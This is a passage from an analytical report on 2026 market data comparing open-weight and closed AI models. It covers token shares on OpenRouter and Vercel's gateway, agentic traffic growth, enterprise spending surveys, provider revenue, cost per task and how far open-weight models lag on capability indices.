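| MiniMax | 1 | 18 trillion |
| Nvidia | 1 | 17 trillion |

Models from Chinese labs accounted for 87% of these tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which OpenRouter offers for free, was the only open-weight model from outside China in the top ten.

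Chinese models dominate open-weight traffic as a whole, though by less than the top ten suggests. Yicai Global counted six Chinese models in the top nine for the week to 22 November, with 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. If all six were open-weight, and the open-weight share that week was between 73% and 78%, the six accounted for 68% to 73% of open-weight tokens. Non-Chinese models had at most about 30%, and probably much less, since the remainder also includes every Chinese model outside the top nine. Tunguz mentions the American lab Arcee as a strong newcomer in the spring.

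One model had an extraordinary share of the late-November total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the latest week of the rankings, after a fall of 28%, so it had processed about 108 trillion the week before. OpenRouter's total for nearly the same seven days was 250 trillion. A single model thus handled about 43% of all tokens, and without it the open-weight share would have been about 61% instead of 78%:

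(0.78 × 250 − 108) ÷ (250 − 108) = 0.61.

The following week's drop of 30 trillion tokens exceeds the combined traffic of the second- and third-placed models. Any weekly share from this period therefore depends heavily on what users of one cheap DeepSeek model were running that week.

### Forty-six times the traffic

OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. It processed nearly half of the year's tokens in the last eight full weeks. Total traffic grew so much that closed models gained traffic even as their share fell, as also happened on Vercel's gateway in July.

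| | Week of 1 December 2025 | Week of 23 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight tokens | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | more than 100 times |
| Closed-model tokens | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | about 15 times |

Agents produced most of the growth. OpenRouter scores every access key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often it calls tools, how quickly one request follows another and how many turns each conversation has. OpenRouter classes keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, while human keys averaged 6 turns and used a tool in 1% of requests.

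Agentic keys accounted for 8% of tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). OpenRouter's report gives 19% for December 2025 and 79% for November 2026, with agentic traffic overtaking human traffic in the week of 2 February 2026. Applied to the weekly totals, the report's two monthly percentages imply that agentic traffic grew from about 1 trillion tokens a week to nearly 200 trillion, while all other traffic grew about twelvefold.

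Agents and open-weight models rose together. Dataconomy quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as describing Chinese open-weight models as "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". Prices are consistent with this link. In early January, the average price per million tokens was $1.00 for agentic keys and $0.82 for human keys. By the week of 9 November, it had fallen to $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys. Moving to cheaper models would produce that fall, but so would reusing more cached text, and these averages are not enough to separate the two effects.

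### More tokens for the same finished job

Rereading inflates the token count of any model that needs more steps. In the earlier example, an agent read 290,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1,475,000 over 50. Suppose an expensive closed model finishes a job in 20 calls, a cheap open-weight model needs 50, and each finishes a thousand jobs. The cheap model's token share is then

1,475,000 ÷ (1,475,000 + 290,000) = 84%,

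though it did half the work.

The customer may be quite happy with this. If the cheap model's tokens cost an eighth as much, each job still costs 36% less, so the customer has little reason to reduce the number of steps the agent takes. Low prices also add to the open-weight total by encouraging people to run jobs they would not have paid for before, or to run the same job several times and keep the best result.

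OpenRouter's traffic totals do not show that open-weight models need more calls than closed ones, and for easy tasks they may not need more. But the example shows that token share is a poor measure of finished work when agents dominate traffic. In November, agentic keys made 21% of requests but sent 79% of tokens, so a share of requests could be quite different from the headline token share.

### Spending since October

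Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter in November. Open-weight models processed 73% to 78% of tokens, so a token from a closed model cost roughly eight to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Free models exaggerate the gap somewhat because they add tokens but no spending.

Listed prices differ by less than that. The Stochastic Parrot found that the typical closed model was priced at 5.6 times the typical open-weight one, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. The larger ratio in use suggests that customers choose the cheaper open-weight models, the more expensive closed ones, or both. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) collected six weeks of OpenRouter data and found that about 80% of volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens and 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more.

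The open-weight share of spending seems to have changed little since spring, despite a large rise in token share. CodeSOTA estimated that the six Chinese labs had 22% of spending in April, and by November all open-weight models had a little over a quarter. The comparison is rough because the groups are not identical and CodeSOTA estimated the dollars from catalogue prices.

Total paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold from early January to late November while spending on them grew 8.4-fold, so the average price fell by 84%. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 39% in the latest four weeks compared with the previous four, while spending hardly changed.

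EconoTimes also reports OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity, which compares growth in tokens with the fall in price. It dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to mid-November. At 1, extra use offsets the lower price and spending stays level. Kedrosky writes that elasticity is falling "ever closer to zero", which overstates the change. At zero, customers would buy no extra tokens when prices fell, but they were still buying many more for about the same money.

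These payment figures exclude free models, resellers and customers who bring their own keys. Vercel's index counts such keys, so a company using its own Anthropic account can add to the index's spending on closed models without appearing in OpenRouter's paid total.

### The two gateways side by side

Open-weight models passed half of all tokens on OpenRouter around May and on Vercel in August. The table has no month with exact, full-month figures for both services, but OpenRouter clearly reached half first.

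| Date | Vercel | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | 31%, first week |
| March 2026 | – | about 40%, ten largest labs |
| April | 11%, later 13% | – |
| June | 29% | about 60%, ten largest labs |
| August | 56% | – |
| September (probably) | over 70% | – |
| November | – | 73% to 78% |

OpenRouter's users may be quicker to try a cheap model. Vercel's counting rule also widens the gap between the two gateways. CodeSOTA estimates that in April DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai had 22% of OpenRouter's tokens, while Xiaomi, Alibaba and StepFun, which Vercel's rule leaves out, had another 30%. CodeSOTA gives no figure for Moonshot. Under Vercel's rule, OpenRouter's open-weight share that spring would have been much lower, though still higher than that of Vercel's gateway.

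Google had the largest token share on both gateways in April, with 38% on Vercel's and 13.3% on OpenRouter, where Xiaomi was 0.3 points behind. DeepSeek had 6.3% on OpenRouter and less than 1% on Vercel's gateway, then grew rapidly on both. By July it was second to Anthropic on Vercel's, and in the autumn it led OpenRouter by a wide margin. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report, describes the seven most-used models on OpenRouter as all open-weight, but by early December two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, ranked fourth and sixth there.

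Anthropic's share of estimated spending in April was far larger than its share of tokens on both gateways, at 61% on Vercel's and 46% on OpenRouter. The price gap between closed and open-weight models was also similar. On Vercel's gateway in August, a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model, which is near the bottom of OpenRouter's range for November.

Average prices fell on both services, but the published spending figures cover different months. Spending on Vercel's gateway was still rising quickly in July, while spending on OpenRouter levelled off in October. Vercel's customers may have become equally careful by then, but the summer data can't establish this.

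### Why two gateways are not two samples of the market

The agreement between the two gateways makes it much less likely that something peculiar to Vercel caused the rise. A new counting rule or one large customer could have moved Vercel's share in August, but neither would have given open-weight models three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, which classifies each model individually. By the autumn, developers who use gateways were sending most of their tokens to open-weight models.

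Developers who do not use gateways may behave differently, and data from a second gateway cannot correct for their absence. OpenRouter's users switch readily, and Tunguz (2025) found that most models there lost 60% to 70% of their users within the first month. The same events also affect both services. A cheap DeepSeek release reaches both at about the same time, and a popular agent that changes its default model could shift traffic on each. Some developers probably use both gateways.

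A hypothetical market shows how far off two matching figures could be. Suppose developers who switch easily produce 10% of all tokens and send 75% of them to open-weight models, while everyone else sends 10%. The open-weight share of the whole market is then

0.10 × 75 + 0.90 × 10 = 16.5%,

yet every gateway that serves the first group reports about 75%.

Gateway data could also understate the use of open-weight models, because much of their traffic never passes through a gateway. Lambert reports that Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day cover only models customised for its clients, and expects the company's full total to be well above 100 trillion. OpenRouter averaged 36 trillion a day in its busiest week of November.

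## Company payments, provider revenue and surveys

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that in August, 3.6% of American businesses paid the services that supply most open-weight models. Among businesses that spend money on AI, the share was 6.4%. Open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway that month.

### Ramp's count of paying firms

Ramp issues company cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 US businesses. Its software reads merchant names and the items on receipts. Ramp (2026) counts a business as a user of an AI product in any month it paid for that product. Ramp has no separate count for open-weight models. Instead, it counts payments to model-serving platforms, which give customers access to many models, and calls this an "imperfect proxy".

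The June and July figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

| Month of 2026 | Paid a platform (share of firms buying AI) | Paid Anthropic (share of all firms) | Paid OpenAI (share of all firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.5% | – | – |
| June | 5.8% | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 6.1% | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 6.4% | 43.8% | 39.8% |

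The first percentage column leaves out firms that buy no AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. In August, 3.6% of all firms paid for the platforms, and about twelve times as many paid for Anthropic. Kharazian reports that by October Anthropic had reached 44.8% of firms and OpenAI 40.6%.

The platforms' share of AI buyers rose by about two-fifths in seven months, far more slowly than the open-weight share of gateway tokens did. Ramp counts each firm once, however much AI it uses. If a firm that already pays for a gateway moves a large agent from Gemini to DeepSeek, the gateway's open-weight share rises but Ramp's figure stays the same.

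Ramp concludes that true open-weight adoption is probably lower than its figure of 6.4%, because the platforms also sell closed models. But the figure also misses companies that use open-weight models without paying those platforms. A company that runs Kimi through Amazon Bedrock pays Amazon, probably as part of a general cloud bill, and a company that runs a model on its own machines pays for hardware. Others buy products built on open-weight models. *美国AI风投报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's customers pay Cursor. The missed companies could outnumber the platform customers who use only closed models, so true adoption could be higher or lower than 6.4%.

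Ramp's customers are not typical of American business either. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, notes that they lean towards technology firms and do not include large enterprises that manage spending through competitors such as American Express. The lean towards technology firms probably raises the platforms' share, but the effect of missing those large enterprises is harder to guess.

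### Heavy users who also buy closed models

In June the median customer of these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, 23 times as much as the median AI buyer. Of the platforms' customers, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of the two.

Ramp concludes from this overlap that open-weight and Chinese models do not appear to be replacing OpenAI or Anthropic. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because a company that moves 90% of its Claude work to GLM 5.2 still pays Anthropic for the rest. A better test would compare what each firm paid Anthropic before and after it began using a platform. Still, platform customers' median total spending on AI rose by 21% between May and June. Ramp also says that first-time AI buyers continued to choose the American labs.

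Ramp has a second, smaller dataset from a product that imports usage records from firms' accounts with AI providers. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic processed 59.8% of the tokens in it and OpenAI 37.2%. DeepSeek had 0.2%, and xAI and Google accounted for the rest. The dataset shows almost no use of open-weight models, probably because it covers only the providers that a firm has connected to the product and so misses most open-weight use. Ramp warns that this sample does not represent all the AI spending it handles.

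### What enterprises reported

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an American venture capital firm's annual report on enterprise AI, estimates that open-weight models accounted for 19% of enterprise usage in September but 4% of spending. For the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, and Menlo combined their answers with other data.

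The Chinese newspaper report by 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the change over a year.

| Open-weight share in US enterprises | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11% | 19% |
| Spending on models | 6% | 4% |

Open-weight models' share of spending fell even as their usage grew. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that enterprises used 22.5 times as many open-weight tokens as a year earlier and 12.1 times as many closed-model tokens, while the average open-weight price fell by a factor of 3.3. Spending on open-weight models therefore grew about sevenfold (22.5 ÷ 3.3 = 6.8). Total spending on models must have grown about tenfold for the open-weight share to fall from 6% to 4%.

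The price gap is somewhat smaller in Menlo's figures than on the gateways. Menlo put the average price per million tokens at $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. Closed models therefore cost 5.4 times as much, compared with 7.8 times on Vercel's gateway in August.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, whose share of enterprise API spending rose from 40% to 55% in the report. It has also backed OpenRouter, so it had some interest in finding demand for open-weight models too. A few companies also account for much of the spending. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) notes that the average enterprise in the report spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, while the median spent about 1.2 times. In a sample of 400, a handful of large buyers could shift the spending shares noticeably.

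In January, the venture firm a16z, which invests in OpenAI, published a survey of chief information officers at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The a16z and Menlo surveys each gave more than half of the market to the lab the firm invests in. The two surveys were eight months apart, and Ramp's October data, in which Anthropic took 60.5% of token spending, support Menlo's ranking of Anthropic first.

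More than a third of the companies in the a16z survey preferred closed models, and that preference was growing. But up to two-thirds had no such preference, even before GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

The rise of open models is recent. In an older survey, from the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked roughly 150 technical leaders at enterprises and startups how they divided their AI work. Open models had 13% of it, down from 19% six months earlier. These figures are shares of workloads, so they can't be combined with the token shares above into one trend.

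Databricks provides some support for the 19%. Its figures come from a gateway, but the customers are more than 10,000 organisations that use its data software, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the open-weight share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. If the rise was steady, the share in mid-September was also about 19%. (It was the share of tokens that quadrupled, and the number of enterprises using open-weight models may have grown much less.)

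The match could be a coincidence, because Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts and excludes traffic that enterprises route through the gateway to outside providers. But both sources suggest that enterprises were using open-weight models much less than the developers on Vercel's gateway, and Databricks' data show the share rising quickly.

### Tokens and revenue at the providers

In November, Lambert tried to estimate the size of the market from the sellers' side, using three American inference providers, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Their businesses depend on open-weight models much more directly than Amazon's or Microsoft's. Lambert plotted the token volumes they have announced, which grow almost exponentially, and compared them with the volumes Google publishes with its earnings.

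The announcements are the weak part of this evidence, and Lambert describes them as marketing-related. For example, Constellation Research reports that Together's traffic grew from roughly 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months. This 13,000-fold increase is so large mainly because the starting figure was so small.

Fireworks' current daily traffic is uncertain. Lambert expects the total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day, because the announced 40 trillion covers only customised models. But Fireworks has said that those models make up more than 95% of its traffic, which would put the total at no more than about 42 trillion.

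The difference also matters for Menlo's estimate that open-weight usage was about 2,900 trillion tokens a month in September. If Fireworks processed 40 trillion tokens a day and Together 400 trillion a month, they would account for 1,600 trillion of that, which is plausible. At 100 trillion a day, Fireworks alone would exceed Menlo's figure for all providers combined. Some of Fireworks' customers are not US enterprises, and its November volume was probably higher than September's, but those differences would have to be large to reconcile the two figures.

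At Menlo's average price of $0.13 per million tokens, Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $1.9 billion a year and Together's traffic about $0.6 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from enterprises, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. At that rate, the two providers combined would earn about a sixteenth as much as OpenAI. Large customers may pay them less than the average price, and customised models may cost more, so these estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

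DeepSeek's revenue was far smaller. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites a report from The Information that the company took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. DeepSeek therefore averaged about $10 million a month, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. The periods overlap only in July, but even DeepSeek's fast growth could not have closed a gap of more than 300 to 1 in August and September. Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek was probably at least as large, since Menlo estimates that enterprises spent nearly twice as much on Anthropic's API as on OpenAI's.

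Despite its low prices, DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, so it spent about 17 cents in direct costs for each dollar of tokens it sold. The company as a whole lost about one and a half times its revenue.

A lab's revenue also leaves out most of what other companies earn by selling its models. Nolan reports that Moonshot was negotiating in August for up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would make from Kimi K3. Even if Moonshot got the full 30%, its revenue would leave out 70 cents of each dollar customers spent on K3 through those companies.

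### Reasons for and against open-weight models

Cost is the reason companies give most readily, though they usually tie it to the difficulty of the task. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an AI tool for building apps, told Gillin that most work done by agents isn't hard, while labs price their best models for the hardest problems. Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev reported almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks from both kinds of model. Both executives' companies pay for the tokens their products use.

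Control of data matters too. Nolan writes that open-weight models give companies more assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. Data retention is another worry. Сизов reports that Anthropic caused some anger when it told users of Claude Fable 5 that it had to keep their data for 30 days. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines sets its own retention rules, but it still has to trust a provider if it rents the model instead.

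Some large buyers have switched to open-weight models because they can fine-tune them. In August Thomson Reuters announced a model based on Alibaba's Qwen for document-review tasks that it had previously run on Claude. But Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Customised models produce most of Fireworks' heavy traffic, so a small group of developers must account for a large number of tokens.

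The need for outside help is also a reason not to use open-weight models. In its 2025 survey, Menlo attributed their stagnation partly to how hard they are to deploy, and about a quarter of developers in Mozilla's survey named maintenance as a challenge. Renting a model hosted by a provider removes much of this work, though someone still has to test the model and check its licence.

Performance was a stronger objection to open models in 2025. Menlo judged that they trailed the best closed models by nine to twelve months. One respondent had started with Llama and DeepSeek but moved everything to closed models because the open ones fell behind. By August 2026, Ramp described the lag as "only a few months".

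Fewer companies seem to avoid Chinese models than before, at least among those that choose open-weight models. In 2025 Menlo found enterprises reluctant to use APIs from Chinese companies. In 2026 it estimated that 89% of US enterprises' spending on open-weight models went to Chinese ones, including 61% to Kimi, while 7% went to Meta's Llama. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models in their services. Companies that refuse to use Chinese models may buy closed ones instead, so the 89% does not measure how many still object.

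Many buyers may also distinguish between a Chinese model and a Chinese supplier. Only 0.3% of the businesses on Ramp paid DeepSeek directly in September, less than a tenth of the share that paid a model-serving platform in August. Renting a Chinese model from an American platform addresses concerns about where the data goes, but not about how the lab trained the model.

### How a few firms can use most of the tokens

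Open-weight models can have a large share of tokens even though few firms pay for them, because spending is so uneven. Suppose 100 firms of equal size buy AI. Six also use open-weight models and spend 23 units each, as Ramp's medians suggest, while the other 94 spend one unit each on closed models. The six firms then account for 138 of the 232 units spent.

If they divide their money as Vercel's customers did in August, 14% of it, or about 19 units, goes to open-weight models. That is 8% of all spending. At Vercel's price ratio of 7.8, those 19 units buy as many tokens as 151 units spent on closed models. The open-weight share of all tokens is therefore

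151 ÷ (151 + 213) = 41%,

and a gateway that served only the six firms would report 56%. So 6% of firms, 8% of spending and a majority of one gateway's tokens can all describe the same market.

Real spending is even more concentrated than in this example. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Companies also buy a lot of AI that never passes through a gateway, such as chat subscriptions for staff. Ramp reported on 30 November that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use companies pay for, whereas agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens that month.

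These differences don't explain the whole gap. Menlo estimated that open-weight models had about 19% of enterprise tokens in September. Their share on Vercel's gateway was probably more than 70%, although business products had produced nearly half of the gateway's traffic in June. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was using an open-weight model then, so large consumer applications may account for much of the gap, but Vercel has not published separate open-weight shares for business and consumer traffic.

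Kimi's shares are also hard to reconcile. It took 61% of enterprises' open-weight spending in Menlo's report, but its developer, Moonshot, received only about 27% of what Vercel's customers spent on the four open-weight labs in July. Kimi K3 was on sale for just half of that month, which explains some of the difference. The rest could come from a few very large Kimi customers in Menlo's sample, or from a real preference among enterprises for a more expensive model than DeepSeek's.

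## Tests of price, capability and safety

In early August 2026, a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about as well on a broad set of tests as models that cost at least seven times as much to run. That helps explain the jump in open-weight traffic that month. The continued rise in the open-weight share on OpenRouter that autumn is harder to explain, because closed labs released models then that were better value on most tests.

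### List prices

In OpenRouter's catalogue in November, the median open-weight model cost $0.352 per million tokens and the median closed model cost $1.975, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Both prices assume three input tokens for every output token, a ratio that suits a chatbot better than an agent, whose tokens are almost all input. The prices also leave out the discount for cached text, and the medians count every model equally, regardless of quality or use.

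The price gap was much smaller among the strongest models. Tunguz compared July prices, assuming nine input tokens for every output token, and found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper, so how much a developer saved by switching to an open-weight model depended on which one they chose.

Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is a more expensive open-weight model. It launched in June at $1.40 per million tokens for input, $4.40 for output and $0.26 for cached input, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices.

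Prices of open-weight models can also rise, though customers can then look for another provider. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price increase for an open model. The open-weight share of Vercel's traffic still passed 70% in the next edition of Vercel's index.

### What one agent's job costs

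The agent from the first section starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 1,000 at each step and makes 50 calls. It reads 1,475,000 tokens in total, but only 54,000 of them for the first time. If it also writes 300 tokens per call and the provider has cached all the earlier text, the job costs 51 cents at GLM 5.2's launch prices.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 54,000 | $1.40 | 7.6 cents |
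| Cached input | 1,421,000 | $0.26 | 36.9 cents |
| Output | 15,000 | $4.40 | 6.6 cents |
| Total | 1,490,000 | | 51.1 cents |

Without the cache discount it would cost $2.13, so a provider with poor caching can cancel most of the benefit of a cheap model.

The same job would cost about $2.55 on Claude Opus 4.8, about five times as much as on GLM. A company that ran a hundred such jobs a day would save roughly $200 daily by using GLM.

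The saving depends on both models needing the same number of calls. If Opus finished in 20 calls, its bill would be only 65 cents and GLM's advantage would shrink from 80% to about 21%. If GLM also failed one time in four and had to start again, its average cost per finished job would be

51.1 ÷ 0.75 = 68 cents,

which is slightly more than Opus, assuming that Opus succeeds the first time.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If an employee is paid $60 an hour, a one-minute check costs $1, which is more than either model costs in this last case. Cheap models are therefore most attractive for tasks they rarely fail or that software can check, such as writing code that has a good set of tests.

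### Measured cost per task

Artificial Analysis measures cost per task. As it explained in June 2026, it runs each model on the tests in its Intelligence Index and divides the total cost by the number of tasks. Using more tokens therefore raises a model's cost per task. The figure does not include the cost of repeating tasks that the model fails.

The table combines July results from Artificial Analysis (2026) with its June score for GPT-5.5 and its chart for the new V4 Flash, which Willison reproduced.

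| Model | Type | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | open-weight | 50 | about $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 51 | $0.21 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | closed | 51 | $0.26 |
| GLM 5.2 | open-weight | 51 | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 55 | $0.99 |

A week before the July comparison, GLM 5.2 was the cheapest model with a score of 51, but two closed models then undercut it. Customers who kept buying GLM 5.2 after that must have had a reason other than price, such as better results on their own work or the freedom to choose a provider, or they hadn't yet compared it with the new models.

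V4 Flash, by contrast, cost about 2.8 cents a task, less than a seventh as much as Luna, and scored one point lower. A customer could run a task on it 35 times for the price of one attempt on GPT-5.5. The "0731" in its name is presumably its release date, 31 July, so it was probably on sale throughout August. That fits the month's spending data, in which most of the added open-weight tokens seemed to be very cheap.

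The price increase of 16 August did not remove this advantage over Luna. If the whole 2.8 cents had paid for output, and output had gone up by the largest factor, 4.6, the task would have cost 13 cents. (This assumes that DeepSeek did not raise its input price by more.)

But when Artificial Analysis updated the index on 4 September, DeepSeek no longer had a model on the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both score and cost. All the models on the frontier came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai. The price increase may have contributed, though the tests had changed too.

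### How far behind open-weight models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its study of January 2023 to October 2025 had found a gap of three months and about 7 points.

The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models because Epoch AI sets a low bar for catching up. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random and recalculates the scores. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

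Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was already five months old. However, the uncertainty range for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could plausibly have matched much newer models.

The gap in points gives a third estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months. Mozilla repeated the four-month average in September, but it also reported a gap of only five points on 1 September, or about four months at the same rate. By that measure, open-weight models had gained ground over the summer.

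Mozilla's other comparison, from the Artificial Analysis index on the same day, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla also reports a two-point gap to Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. The two comparisons would be consistent if both refer to the same open model and the closed leader was Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token as Fable 5. The open model's relative price can double or halve depending on which Claude model it is compared with.

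Gaps in index points can't be compared directly across versions of the tests. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and GPT-5.5 a score of 60. After the June revision they had 43 and 55, so the gap had doubled from 6 to 12 points. Mozilla's three-point gap comes from version 4.1.1, and by December Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.2, which has different tests.

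*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) avoids this problem by using a separate scale, the Progress Index. The index uses item response theory (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*), a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can therefore place models on one scale even if they took different tests.

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release. It grows by a day each day until an open-weight lab releases a better model.

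The closed releases of October to December, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, gave closed models a clear lead again, but open-weight models were no further behind in time than they had been in the summer. The difference between the 93-day lag and Epoch AI's four months doesn't show progress, because the two figures come from different tests and rules. Buyers who want an American open-weight model face a longer lag, as the best one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

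Epoch AI gives two reasons why its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their labs tune them more heavily for public ones, and closed labs sometimes don't release their best models. Only the first reason matters much to a developer choosing a model, because developers can't buy unreleased models.

### Which work a lag of a few months affects

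The lag varies widely between tasks. Mozilla collected K3's results on several benchmarks, most of which the labs ran themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On FrontierSWE, a test of real software-engineering problems, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6.

K3 did worst relative to Fable 5 on professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro had trouble finding several facts scattered through a very long text, getting 41% correct compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That weakness could matter for agents with long histories.

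These results fit Vercel's gateway data, in which DeepSeek gained more in coding than in back-office work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 had improved enough to do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

Mozilla's own figures don't support its stronger claim about long tasks, that "Under eight hours either model does the job". Mozilla puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the model fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. It estimates that the horizon for open models is shorter by a factor of 1.74, or about seven hours. An open model would therefore fail half of the tasks of that length, and many customers would pay more to avoid that.

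### The best model at each budget

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the most capable model at a given cost per task. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of budgets at the end of June, 20% at the end of September and 3% on 31 October.

Village sells data tools that work inside Claude and ChatGPT, and it published the study partly to advertise them. This ties its business to closed labs but gives it no obvious reason to prefer a particular result. Village describes its method in enough detail to follow.

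For each model, Village estimates a capability score from public benchmarks and a cost per task from what evaluators paid. It then sets 201 budgets between 1% and 300% of the cost of GPT-5 at high effort, each about 3% above the one before, and finds the highest-scoring model within each budget. The range from 1% to 2% of GPT-5's cost therefore counts as much as the range from 100% to 200%. June's 41% corresponds to a tenfold range of prices, and October's 3% to a range in which the highest price is about 19% above the lowest.

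DeepSeek V4 Flash alone had been the best buy at nearly a third of budgets in June. GPT-6 Luna (released in September), GPT-6.1 Terra (October) and Claude Haiku 5.5 took over most of the budget range that open-weight models had held. Village suggests that closed labs can train cheap models on the outputs of their own best ones and may also have lower running costs because of their scale.

The October figure was the lowest Village found, but large swings are normal in this series. The open-weight share was 7% in June 2025, 52% three months later and 30% by the end of that year. One cheap release from DeepSeek can lead across a wide range of budgets until a closed lab undercuts it. The share also depends on the range of budgets included. When Village widened the range to between 0.3% of GPT-5's cost and ten times its cost, the October share rose to 16%, because very small open-weight models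 lead at the lowest budgets.

### Why traffic kept moving the other way

Developers did not follow Village's ranking that autumn. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens reached 78% in late November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for more than half of those open-weight tokens, although on 31 October it had been the best buy at almost none of the budget levels.

Part of the explanation is that Village weights every budget equally, while most of OpenRouter's traffic goes to cheap models. Open-weight models can therefore have most of the traffic even if they win only at low budgets. But this can't be the whole explanation, because V4.1 Flash is cheap and still won almost nothing. Two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, won the lowest budgets.

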